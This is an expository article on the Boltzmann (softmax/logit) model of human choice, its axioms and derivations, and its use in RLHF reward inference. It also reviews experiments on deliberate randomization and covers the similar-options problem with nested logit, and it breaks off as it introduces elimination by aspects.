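# Shortcomings of the Boltzmann model of human choice, and the alternatives

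## The Boltzmann model and what it assumes

The Boltzmann model is a formula for the probability that a person picks each of their options. It gives every option a number, called its reward, that measures how good the option is to that person, and makes the probability of picking the option proportional to the exponential of its reward. Someone who follows the formula is most likely to pick the best option but sometimes picks a worse one, and does so more often when the two are close in reward. Machine-learning researchers call the model softmax or Boltzmann rationality, after the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics. Economists know it as the multinomial logit, with utility in place of reward, and use it to model consumer demand, voting and behaviour in laboratory games.

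A program can also use the formula in reverse, searching for the rewards that would have made a person's recorded choices most probable. Researchers call this reward inference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots to give answers that people like, uses it to turn people's judgements into a score that the chatbot is trained to increase. A wrong formula for how people choose can produce a wrong score, so whoever picks the formula needs to know what it assumes.

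### One choice among three options

Call the options a person is choosing among the choice set, and write $r_i$ for the reward of option $i$. The Boltzmann model is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta r_j)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole choice set. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option has the same probability, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1.

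Take a diner for whom the soup has reward 2, the salad 1 and the sandwich 0.

| Option | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2 | 66.5% | 95.0% |
| Salad | 1 | 24.5% | 4.7% |
| Sandwich | 0 | 9.0% | 0.2% |

Rewards affect the probabilities only through their differences. Soup is exp(β) times as likely as salad, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and 20 times at β = 3, and adding ten to all three rewards would not change the table. If the sandwich is taken off the menu at β = 1, the soup's probability rises to 73.1% and the salad's to 26.9%, but the ratio between them is still 2.7. The ratio of two options' probabilities does not change when other options are added or removed, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

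### From IIA to the exponential

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce based a theory of choice on IIA, which he called the Choice Axiom. His basic result is that if choices satisfy the axiom, every option has a positive number $v_i$ such that its probability in any choice set is $v_i$ divided by the sum of the numbers in that set (restated in Yellott, 1977, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment...*). To find these numbers, we can give the soup the number 1 and every other dish the ratio of its probability to the soup's. The ratios are the same on every menu, so one list of numbers reproduces the probabilities on all of them.

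The Boltzmann model writes Luce's $v_i$ as $\exp(\beta r_i)$. Any positive $v_i$ can be written this way, so if the rewards are whatever numbers fit the data, the exponential is only notation. It becomes a real assumption when the reward is something defined independently of the choices, such as money or points in a game. Someone who chose each option with probability proportional to the money it offered would satisfy Luce's axiom but would not fit the Boltzmann model with money as the reward.

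Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, closes that gap with a stronger condition: the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their rewards, through one function ψ that is the same for every pair. Let option a beat option b by $d_1$ in reward, and let b beat c by $d_2$. The ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c has to equal the ratio of a to c, so

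$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2).$$

If better options also have higher probability, ψ is increasing. The only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials, $\psi(d) = \exp(\beta d)$ with $\beta > 0$. Luce used the same argument and credited Adams and Messick with the technical proof.

The argument needs three options. With two, there is only one ratio and nothing to multiply it by, so any increasing function of the reward difference meets the condition. Pitis points out that people normally compare two answers at a time for RLHF, so IIA alone gives no reason to prefer the Boltzmann model's logistic curve for pairs.

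Pairwise comparisons can still test the curve, but the curve is then a separate assumption from IIA. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model the odds multiply, so 3 to 1 and 3 to 1 make 9 to 1, and A should beat C 90% of the time. A model with normally distributed errors combines the two figures by a different rule, which Yellott also gives, and predicts about 91%. IIA would imply the 90% figure if it also held when the same people chose among all three answers at once, but it has no bearing on which figure is right if they only ever see pairs.

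Pitis's axioms don't determine β, and Pitis adds a further condition on what a menu is worth to derive the soft Bellman equation for sequences of actions. Pitis also uses the axioms as a standard for what an artificial agent should do, whereas Luce set out to describe human choice. Proving that a certain kind of consistency leads to the Boltzmann formula doesn't show that diners or raters have that consistency. The evidence has to come from their choices, and Pitis suggests testing whether the logarithm of the ratio of two options' probabilities changes when other options are added or removed.

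### Random errors: logit and probit

A second way to derive the formula starts from what might happen in the person's mind. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each option produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that people pick the option with the strongest impression. In current terms, the impression is the reward plus a random error, and a model in which the person picks the option with the highest total is called a random utility model. Thurstone assumed that the errors were normally distributed. If they are also independent and have equal spread, the model is called the probit model.

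If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one, the model becomes the logit, which is exactly the Boltzmann model. The Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential, is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side, and it is one of the limiting laws for the largest of many random numbers. The proof that it yields the formula, which Yellott attributes to Holman and Marley, can be pictured as a race between clocks, one for each option. Clock $i$ rings after a random, exponentially distributed wait, at a rate of $\exp(\beta r_i)$. The chance that it rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula. Taking minus the logarithm of each waiting time turns the earliest ring into the largest number, and each number is $\beta r_i$ plus a Gumbel error.

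β therefore also measures how small the errors are. Their standard deviation, in units of reward, is about 1.28/β. For the diner, the typical error is larger than the gap between soup and salad at β = 1 and less than half that gap at β = 3.

Yellott himself showed that, among models with independent errors that all come from one distribution, only those with Gumbel errors reproduce Luce's axiom for choices among three or more options. For choices between two options, other distributions also work. One of them, which Yellott adapts from the statistician Laha, has a formula at least a page long, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it.

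Other kinds of error can break the axiom. Pitis gives the example of an agent that draws a random guess of each option's worth and picks the option with the highest guess. The guess for a is 2 or 5 with equal chance, the guess for b is 0 or 4 with equal chance, and the guess for c is always 3. When only a and b are available, the agent picks a three times as often as b. When c is added, it picks a only twice as often as b, because c now has the highest guess when a's is 2 and b's is 0.

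According to Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), economists have not found a good reason why human errors should follow a Gumbel distribution. Yellott tried to justify the assumption by imagining someone who chooses first among a coffee, a tea and a milk, and then among *k* identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should be the same both times, and within the family of random utility models he studied, only Gumbel errors guarantee this. But this argument covers only the case in which every drink is duplicated equally. If only extra cups of coffee are added, the Boltzmann model raises the total probability of choosing coffee, which economists call the red bus and blue bus problem.

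### Ignorance and the price of attention

The two other common justifications don't rely on random errors. One is the principle of maximum entropy, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives as the standard defence of the model in that field. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's average reward falls short of the best available by some fixed amount. Many sets of choice probabilities fit that description. The principle is to use the most spread-out set, the one with the highest entropy, because any other would build in information the observer doesn't have. The Boltzmann formula gives that set, and the size of the shortfall fixes β. The diner at β = 1 gets an average reward of about 1.58 out of a possible 2, and no other set of probabilities with that average is as spread out. An observer who knew more, for instance that the diner always misreads the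 same line of the menu, would get a different distribution from the same principle.

The justification from information costs is about the person. In Matějka and McKay's model, people begin with beliefs about how good each option is and can study the options before choosing, at a cost λ per unit of information, measured by how much the studying reduces their uncertainty (its entropy). The best strategy leads to choice probabilities proportional to

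$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r_i + \alpha_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

so that 1/λ takes the place of β. The additional weight $\alpha_i$ comes from the person's beliefs before looking, and it favours options that seemed promising at the outset. The weights are equal, and the standard Boltzmann model returns, when the options are interchangeable in the person's mind beforehand. A rater who sees two unlabelled answers in random order may come close to that. A rater who expects the longer answer to be better does not, and the Boltzmann model would then credit length with reward that belongs to the expectation.

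With unequal weights, Matějka and McKay's chooser also behaves in ways the Boltzmann model does not allow. It ignores an option known to duplicate another, and adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which cannot happen in any random utility model. The derivation also depends on its cost function for information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) showed that with other cost functions, and for a given set of prior beliefs, the same kind of reasoning can lead to any random utility model in which the error adds to the reward, including the probit.

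Pitis lists several of these derivations and takes their agreement as a sign of the formula's structural importance. But three of the six earlier axiomatic derivations on his list assume IIA outright, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Those three show how much follows from IIA and don't establish whether people satisfy it.

### β and the scale of reward

Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A diner with rewards 2, 1 and 0 at β = 3 has the same choice probabilities as one with rewards 6, 3 and 0 at β = 1. Choices therefore identify only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, and Pitis concludes that any claim about the right value of β is empty until somebody fixes that scale. Econometricians usually fix it by convention. Lecture slides on the *Multinomial logit* from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory set the scale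 parameter to 1, with the warning that the parameter still exists even though it cannot be identified.

If two groups of raters have the same preferences but one is more careless, a program that fits each group separately with β fixed at 1 will wrongly estimate that the careless group has weaker preferences. To distinguish carelessness from weak preferences, the analyst needs outside information, such as payoffs known in advance, or the assumption that both groups share one reward. Under that assumption, the data determine the ratio of the two groups' β values, but not either value.

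### Where preference learners use it

The most common use is the paired comparison. With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who proposed it in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta (r_A - r_B))}$$

In RLHF, A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts a reward model, which scores answers, until this curve fits the raters' choices. Standard practice uses one fixed β to represent how noisy all the feedback is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this practice and proposes varying β instead.

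The second use of the Boltzmann model is learning from demonstrations. A person steers a robot arm or drives a car, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the recorded behaviour. The option chosen is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, and its reward is usually the sum of the rewards along it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the model extends to other kinds of feedback. A grounding function maps each possible piece of feedback, such as pressing an emergency stop, to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. The Boltzmann formula then applies as if the person had chosen among those trajectories or distributions.

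The third use is predicting behaviour from a known reward. For example, a robot that shares a kitchen with someone can assume that person's goal and use the Boltzmann model to predict where they will go next. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue that if the model cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. They left experiments on reward inference to later work, but their argument makes prediction a useful test bed, since it is usually impossible to check an inferred reward the way one can check a forecast.

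### The assumptions underneath

All three uses rest on the same five assumptions:

- The options are independent. The error on one option has nothing to do with the error on another, so ten paraphrases of an answer count as ten separate chances to win.
- One error distribution serves for every option. Its Gumbel shape decides how often a clearly worse option beats a better one, a point on which the logit and the probit part company when rewards are far apart.
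- The noise is constant. The same β holds for an easy comparison and a hard one, and for the first judgement of the day and the three-hundredth.
- Nobody lapses. Every mistake becomes rarer as the reward gap widens, so at β = 1 a person picks the worse of two options ten units apart about once in 22,000 tries. A rater who clicks the wrong button once in a hundred will break that prediction however clear the case.
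- Choices have no memory. Each one comes with a fresh error, so a mistake made yesterday is no more likely today, and with enough data the mistakes average out.

The last assumption also rules out learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats the Boltzmann model as a description of someone who cannot fully optimise a reward. To describe someone still finding out what they like, the paper has to add a separate assumption that the learner's estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

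Some researchers want to go further than repairing these assumptions. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call the view that people are noisy but unbiased plainly wrong. They want models that vary with the person and the setting and change during the interaction. Their position paper sets out research questions but offers no replacement model, and they concede that simple models remain in use because they keep learning tractable. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite framing effects, loss aversion and other systematic errors that random noise cannot reproduce. They also list random utility models as an alternative to the Boltzmann model, although by Yellott's account the Boltzmann model is itself one of them. Their deeper objection is that people act on reasons and values that cannot be reduced to a single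 number per option. Changing the error term would not answer this objection, because the probit and the other random utility models also start by assigning each option a single number.

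## Deciding whether the randomness is error, changing preference or deliberate

The error term in the Boltzmann model makes a person's choices vary but doesn't explain why. Someone who picks A over B seven times out of ten may be choosing B by mistake the other three times, may really want B on those occasions, or may prefer to hedge by choosing a mix. The formula can fit the 70% in all three cases, but the person wants something different in each, so anyone trying to help them should act differently in each.

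### Three models of variable choice

*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) sorts economists' models of variable choice into the same three groups and takes one model from each.

For mistakes around a fixed preference they use the drift diffusion model, which comes from psychology. The person's rewards never change, but the person has to work them out from noisy evidence, and adds each new scrap to a running total:

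$$X(t) = X(t-1) + \alpha\,(r_A - r_B) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here α is a constant between 0 and 1, and ε(t) is a normal error with variance 1, drawn anew at each step. The total starts at zero. The person picks A if it rises above a threshold $b$ and B if it falls below $-b$. In continuous time, the probability of picking A is exactly the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β = 2αb. People who wait for more evidence have a larger $b$ and so a higher β.

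For changing preferences they use a random utility model in which the person draws a whole set of rewards afresh from a distribution μ and then picks the best option without error:

$$P(A) = \mu(\{r : r_A > r_B\})$$

The random draw represents things an observer can't see, such as the person's mood or what they have just learned. The Boltzmann model also fits this description if we interpret its Gumbel errors as real changes in reward. So for a single pair of options, mistakes and changing preferences can lead to the same formula.

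The model of deliberate randomizing needs a different starting point. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, give the person a fixed preference over gambles, including the gambles that the person can make by choosing at random. Let $M$ be a menu, let $\mathrm{co}(M)$ be every gamble that mixing its options can produce, and let $\bar\rho(M)$ be the gamble that the person's choice probabilities do produce. The model requires that

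$$\bar\rho(M) \succsim q \quad \text{for every } q \in \mathrm{co}(M)$$

where $\succsim$ means "at least as good as". It also requires the person to prefer a gamble that plainly pays more. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that choices fit this model exactly when they satisfy a consistency condition. If the gamble chosen from a second menu was also available on the first, nothing on the second menu may plainly beat the gamble chosen from the first, and the same must hold along longer chains of menus.

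Someone who ranks gambles by expected utility never strictly prefers to randomize between two of them, because the mixture is never worth more than the better one. A person can strictly prefer to randomize if they score every gamble twice, once cautiously and once adventurously, and value it by the lower of the two expected scores.

| Gamble | Cautious score | Adventurous score | Value (the lower score) |
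|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| B every time | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| C every time | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A 70% of the time, B 30% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

No other mixture of the three options does better than the one in the last row, so this person picks A 70% of the time and B 30%. Yet they would take B if they could have only one of the two. A Boltzmann model fitted to their choices would wrongly rank A above B.

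If B is removed from the menu, the person always chooses C, and A's share falls from 70% to zero, because A was only worth choosing as a hedge alongside B. No random utility model allows an option's share to fall when another option is removed, a restriction called Regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their model must violate Regularity somewhere unless the person randomizes only between options they like equally.

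### What a helper should do about the 70%

If the choices of B are mistakes, A is better than B by ln(0.7/0.3)/β, or about 0.85/β, and a helper should provide A every time. The person's own choices average 0.59/β more than always getting B would, so the helper improves on them by about 0.25/β.

If the person's preferences change, A is the better option on 70% of occasions, and the helper should find out which kind of occasion it is or let the person choose. When the Gumbel errors count as real changes in reward, choosing for themselves earns the person 1.20/β more on average than always getting B. A helper who always provided A would leave them about 0.36/β worse off on average than if they chose for themselves. This case differs from the previous one only in how the errors are interpreted, since the data, the fitted rewards and β are the same.

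Even the gap of 0.85/β depends on the Gumbel assumption. If the rewards can have any distribution, we can't infer from the 70% how much better A is on the days it is better. Someone who mildly prefers A on most days and badly needs B on the rest might be better off with B every day than with A every day.

If the person likes the mixture, no single difference in utility between A and B describes what they want. The helper should keep both options open or choose between them with a suitably weighted coin. In the example above, a helper who always provided the majority choice, A, would give the person the worst gamble in the table.

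### Asking the same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva designed an experiment to distinguish deliberate randomizing from error and changing preference. They asked 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between pairs of lotteries, each paying one of four amounts on the roll of a four-sided die. Payoffs were in tokens, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. In three of the ten pairs, one lottery dominated the other. For example, one paid 103 tokens on every face and the other paid 98. In three "easy" pairs, neither lottery dominated, but one was clearly better. In four "hard" pairs, neither was clearly better. In one of these, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

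In the first part of the experiment, the repeats of each pair were far apart, and nobody told the students to expect them. In a later part, the students saw seven of the pairs three times in a row, after the experimenters told them they would. Only one randomly drawn round counted for payment. If the draw fell on one of those three repeats, a student who had answered A, A, B had a two-thirds chance of getting A and a one-third chance of getting B, so varying the answers was a way to randomize between the two options.

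The strongest test for deliberate randomness is to ask people the same question three times in a row, after telling them it will be repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a person's mood stays the same over three consecutive screens and that nobody gathers more evidence on a question they have just answered. If so, neither mistakes nor changing preferences would make the three answers differ.

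90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repeats were far apart, and 71% did when the repeats were in a row. Almost all of these changes were on the hard pairs. When the repeats were in a row, 70% of students varied their answers on a hard pair, 6% on an easy one and none on the pair where one option dominated the other. The students took a median of 7 seconds over the first showing of a hard pair and 2 seconds over each repeat, about the time it takes to move the mouse. Among students who varied their answers when the repeats were in a row and whose written explanations two coders classified the same way, 79% said they had done it on purpose. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try." In the first part of the experiment, 29% of students also paid a token at least once to let a coin decide.

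In three smaller experiments, students answered the same question three times in a row. In one, where the stakes were ten times higher, 13 of 26 students varied their answers. So did 34% of students choosing between payments on different dates, and 42% of those dividing money between themselves and two others. Hedging could explain varied answers about lotteries, but the options in the last two experiments contained no lottery.

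These percentages count people who varied their answers at least once, but in the first part, more than 78% of the students' sets of three answers to the same question were identical. The result also depends on the assumption that the noise stays the same from one screen to the next. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model could produce the same data if it drew a new shock for every answer, even when the person knows the question is a repeat.

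### Whether randomizing is a stable habit

Later experiments suggest that randomising is common and is a trait of the individual. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* (2026) summarises two. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen's *Stable Randomisation* (2023) found that 17% of participants never mixed when asked the same question several times in a row, while 52% always did. In Agranov and Ortoleva's follow-up on ranges of randomisation, participants could randomise at every row of a list of choices, and over 75% did so in at least two thirds of the questions.

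Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) object in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that noise can also produce a stable habit of varying one's answers. *Stable Randomisation* counts people as mixers if they pick their most common answer less than 90% of the time. People whose judgement is noisier than average, or who are often close to indifferent, would meet that standard in task after task without wanting to randomize. A wide range over which someone randomizes could likewise mean that their preferences are imprecise, as Agranov and Ortoleva concede.

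### The case that most of it is noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that variation mostly tracks strength of preference, meaning how far apart two options are in reward, as the Boltzmann and probit models both assume. They note that in the original experiment, the average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy pairs and by 0 to 7.25 in the hard ones, with nothing in between, so the pairs labeled hard may have been little more than pairs with close payoffs. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility explained little of the variation, but their statistical model also included a separate variable for hard pairs, which absorbed most of the effect.

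Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between the lotteries in 37 pairs, 30 of them new, and showed each pair four times in random order. They estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs. Students answered more consistently when the two lotteries were further apart on that estimate. They changed their answer at least once on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new ones and 1.5% of the easy ones.

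The same students then chose mixtures directly. For each pair of lotteries, they picked one of five urns, each holding four balls marked with one lottery or the other, so they could choose any mixture in steps of 25%. They picked a mixed urn, with balls for both lotteries, a quarter of the time, and more often when the lotteries were close. If people vary their answers to carry out a mixture they like, a student who picked an urn with 75% of its balls marked for one lottery should earlier have chosen that lottery three times out of four. The earlier answers matched the urn in 15% of the 945 cases in which a student picked a mixed one.

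A student who mentally tossed a weighted coin for every answer would match the right proportion exactly only about 40% of the time. But the data don't fit coin-tossing either. Students gave the same answer all four times in 61% of the 945 cases, whereas coin-tossing would produce this in about 25%.

Two online experiments measured how often people would let a coin decide for them. In one, with 225 participants, halving all the payoffs, which brings the lotteries closer in value, raised the use of a free coin from 4.7% to 5.5% of choices. In the other, with 221 participants, people used a free coin in 11.9% of choices and a coin with a small fee in 4.5%, and 165 of them never paid for one. Most participants who noticed that questions were repeated said they had tried to answer consistently.

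None of these experiments repeated a question back to back, so they don't contradict the 71% figure. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept it as evidence that some people like to randomize when the experimenter makes the option obvious, but say that announcing the repeats may itself encourage people to vary their answers. They object to extending the result to ordinary repeated choices.

The two lotteries in the dominated pair, at 98 and 103 tokens, are close in utility, so a model that adds a separate error to each option predicts frequent mistakes. Only 4 of the 103 students in Zurich varied their choice on this pair. A model in which the person's attitude to risk fluctuates predicts no such mistakes, because nobody who likes money prefers 98 tokens to 103, whatever their attitude to risk. On this question, changing preferences fit better than the Boltzmann model's independent errors.

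Adeney tested people's liking for mixtures by offering them their own mixtures back. Of 900 people recruited online, 676 remained after checks on comprehension and completeness. In the basic version, participants set a slider to mix two lotteries, and later set another to divide the weight between one of those lotteries and their mixture. Someone who chose the mixture because it was the best available should now put all the weight on it. Adeney accepted any weight of at least 90%, and 14.8% of the mixed answers met this threshold, fewer than the 18.2% that random slider positions would give. The figure rose to 23.7%, above chance, when Adeney told participants that the lotteries they had specified would return, so the low result is probably due in part to people not recognising their own mixtures.

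Adeney's test for noisy choice is looser. Participants who first put 70% on lottery A presumably prefer it, and should put more than half the weight on A when they face the mixture. About 76% of the mixed answers fit this pattern, but chance alone would give 60%, or 69% after allowing for how often people chose an even split, so the lead over chance is only 7 to 16 points. Either mistakes or fluctuating preferences could explain the pattern. Adeney concludes that a policymaker should usually give people the option they choose most often, not a mixture that copies their choice frequencies.

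In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli draw the opposite conclusion from similar data. They repeated the original design with 49 students at the University of Southern California and found that 84% varied their answers when the repeats were far apart and 65% when they were in a row. They also measured how far each student's mouse strayed from a straight line to the chosen lottery, as a sign of being torn between the two. For most students with the repeats far apart, the mouse strayed no more when they switched answers than when they didn't. Adamo and Coricelli take this as evidence of deliberate balancing, arguing that noise would make the switches look more conflicted. The exceptions were 12 students who varied on pairs where one lottery dominated the other. Their mouse paths were more erratic when they switched, which looks like error.

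That inference depends on a theory of how noise should affect a hand movement, and the sample is small. Students who varied their choices on a given hard pair in one part were no more likely to do so on the same pair in the other part, which is odd if one deliberate habit causes both. In a side analysis, expected utility with random errors fitted the choices better than a simple coin-tossing model, though Adamo and Coricelli call that comparison inconclusive.

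For most preference data, in which questions are rarely repeated and raters aren't told when they are, the evidence favours treating variation as noise that grows as the options get closer. Raters may also have less reason to hedge, because someone who earns the same whichever chatbot answer they pick has no payoff at stake, unlike the students in Los Angeles.

### A test to run on choice data

The first step, before testing these explanations, is to find out what the 70% is a percentage of. If each rater judged each pair once, it is the share of raters who chose A, and seven in ten may always prefer A while the other three always prefer B. Only repeated answers from the same person can reveal variation within a person.

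A workable test hides repeats of some comparisons among other questions, and shows a few others three times in a row after warning people about the repetition. It should include some pairs in which one option is plainly worse. Someone who picks A 70% of the time, independently on each repeat, will give mixed answers to a question asked three times in 63% of cases. For someone who picks A 90% of the time, the figure is only 27%, so the test needs many pairs.

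| Pattern | Most natural reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary when repeats are far apart, but not in a row | Mistakes or changing preferences | Deliberate randomizers who want to look consistent once they notice the repeats |
| Answers vary in a row, after a warning | Deliberate randomizing | Fresh noise at every answer, or raters who take the warning as an invitation to vary |
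| The plainly worse option wins now and then | Mistakes | A quality the rater values and the analyst missed |
| An option's share falls when another option leaves the menu | Deliberate randomizing | Beliefs formed before looking, as in Matějka and McKay's model of costly attention |

The last row requires menus of three or more options, so it can't be used with data made up only of pairs. The third row also needs care, because an occasional choice of the worse option may be a lapse, an error unrelated to the rewards.

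Most variation occurs on close calls, where nothing in the table distinguishes mistakes from changing preferences. Asking people why they changed their answer is easy but of limited help. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked their students, none of the 75 whose explanations the coders classified the same way reported a mistake. This is weak evidence against mistakes, because people can't report errors they don't notice.

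## Duplicate and similar options

Whatever causes the randomness, the Boltzmann model's assumption of independent errors is hard to believe when two of the options are nearly identical. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. He imagined someone choosing between recordings of a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, then added a second recording of the same symphony under a different conductor. Most economists now use buses in this example instead of recordings.

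### The red bus and the blue bus

A commuter likes driving to work and taking a blue bus equally, so the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 1/2. If the bus company then paints half its buses red, the model counts the red and blue buses as separate options and gives all three 1/3, even though the commuter doesn't care about the colour. Purdue University's *Nested logit lecture* calls this unrealistic, because the car should stay at 1/2 and the two buses should share the rest.

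Changing β doesn't help, because equal rewards lead to equal probabilities at any β. Changing the rewards doesn't help either. If the commuter is evenly split between every pair, all three rewards have to be equal, and the model again gives each option a probability of one third. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) point out in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* that no choice of Luce's numbers comes close to the common-sense answer.

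Whether a second bus reduces driving depends on what makes the commuter's choice vary. If the commuter drives when it rains, the rain counts against both buses, so a second bus doesn't change how often they drive. If the buses ran at different times and the commuter took whichever vehicle was ready first, a second bus should make them drive less often. The Boltzmann model treats every new option as in this second case.

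The same error affects ordinary forecasts. When a city improves its light rail, the Boltzmann model predicts that new riders will come from the other ways of travelling in proportion to how many people use each. In an example from TFResource's *Nested Logit Model*, a guide for travel forecasters, light rail gains 6.5 percentage points from people who drive alone, 1.5 from carpools and 1 from buses. In reality, most new light-rail riders used to take the bus or share a car.

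*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested how adding similar options affects people choosing a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Some participants saw one route around the left and an equally long one around the right, and 47.5% of them went left. The others also saw two more routes on the right, much like the first. The Boltzmann model predicts that only 23% of this second group would go left, but 41% did. That is significantly different from the Boltzmann prediction, but not from the 47.5% we would expect if people treated the three right-hand routes as one. However, the second group had only 37 people, so the data are also compatible with the extra routes having a moderate effect.

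### Testing for it with the log ratio

The test that Pitis suggests is easy to run if the analyst controls the menus. Fix two options, a and b, and calculate

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

on a menu that contains only those two. Then add or remove other options and calculate it again. If IIA holds, it stays the same. For the car and the blue bus it is 0 when they are the only options. If common sense is right, it rises to ln 2, or 0.69, when the red bus arrives, because the car is now twice as likely as the blue bus.

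An 80% chance of detecting a shift that large at the 5% significance level requires about 160 independent choices on each menu. A shift half as large requires roughly four times as many. The added option should closely resemble either a or b, because an option unlike both may leave the ratio unchanged even when people group similar options together.

When choices are pooled from many people, the ratio of car to blue bus choices can change even if everyone follows the Boltzmann model. Suppose half of the commuters almost always drive and the other half almost always take a bus. If a new red bus takes half of the blue bus's riders, the car's share stays at about 1/2 and the group's log ratio of car to blue bus rises by about 0.69. Gul and colleagues prove that a mixture of Boltzmann choosers with different rewards can come as close as we like to any random utility model. A shift in pooled data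 therefore shows that a single Boltzmann model doesn't describe the group, but each person in it may still follow one.

Analysts who can't change the menus can use a statistical test instead. One of the more common, according to Purdue University's lecture, is Small and Hsiao's (1985). It splits the data and checks, roughly, whether rewards estimated from the full choice set still fit when some options are left out.

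### Nested logit

The most common fix is the nested logit model, which sorts the options into groups called nests. In the example, the two buses form one nest and the car forms another. We can picture the person as choosing a nest and then an option inside it, though the model doesn't require people to decide in that order.

Inside nest $k$, the Boltzmann model applies with its own inverse temperature $\beta_k$:

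$$P(i \mid k) = \frac{\exp(\beta_k r_i)}{\sum_{j \in k} \exp(\beta_k r_j)}$$

The nest as a whole has a value that depends on everything in it:

$$V_k = \frac{1}{\beta_k} \ln \sum_{j \in k} \exp(\beta_k r_j)$$

For a nest with one option, $V_k$ is just that option's reward. For a nest of $n$ equally good options, it is their reward plus $(\ln n)/\beta_k$. The person chooses among nests by a Boltzmann formula on these values, with a cross-nest parameter μ in place of β:

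$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(\mu V_k)}{\sum_m \exp(\mu V_m)}$$

The probability of an option is the product $P(k)\,P(i \mid k)$.

Give the car and both buses a reward of 0, and set $\beta_k$ to 1 and μ to 0.5. The bus nest has a value of ln 2, or 0.69, and the car's nest has a value of 0. The bus nest therefore has weight exp(0.5 × 0.69) = 1.41 against the car's 1. The buses get 59% together, or about 29% each, and the car gets 41%. Only the ratio μ/$\beta_k$ matters here:

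| μ/$\beta_k$ | Both buses together | Car | Correlation between the two buses' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 48.3% | 0.99 |

At a ratio of 1, the model is the ordinary Boltzmann model. As the ratio approaches 0, the probability of choosing the car returns to 50%. In the route experiment, a ratio of about a quarter would reproduce the 41% who went left.

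The last column shows why this works. Nested logit is a random utility model in which options in the same nest share part of their error. EPFL's lecture slides *Nested logit models* give the correlation between their errors as $1 - \mu^2/\beta_k^2$. An option's total error has a standard deviation of 1.28/μ, and the part unique to that option shrinks as $\beta_k$ grows. When $\beta_k$ is large, buses in the same nest share nearly all of their error.

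Raising $\beta_k$ is a safer way to lower the ratio than lowering μ. A μ close to 0 would make every nest about equally likely, however good or bad its options, which is a much stronger assumption than that the buses are alike.

Paired comparisons alone can also reveal a nest, which is useful in RLHF, where some of the answers being compared are near-copies. Suppose commuters are split evenly between the blue bus and the car, and the red bus has wifi, worth 0.1 in reward, with $\beta_k$ = 20 for the buses and μ = 1. They choose the red bus over the blue one 88% of the time, because little else distinguishes the two, but over the car only 52% of the time, because the pros and cons of driving matter much more than the wifi. Under the Boltzmann model the odds multiply, so they should also choose the red bus over the car 88% of the time. A large gap between the predicted and actual figures, found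 mostly where two of the three options are alike, suggests a nest.

### Elimination by aspects

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a model in which similarity between options comes from the features they share. Each feature, or aspect, has a weight. The person draws a feature with probability proportional to its weight, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this with the remaining options until only one is left. A feature that all the remaining options share eliminates nothing, so it has no effect on the choice.

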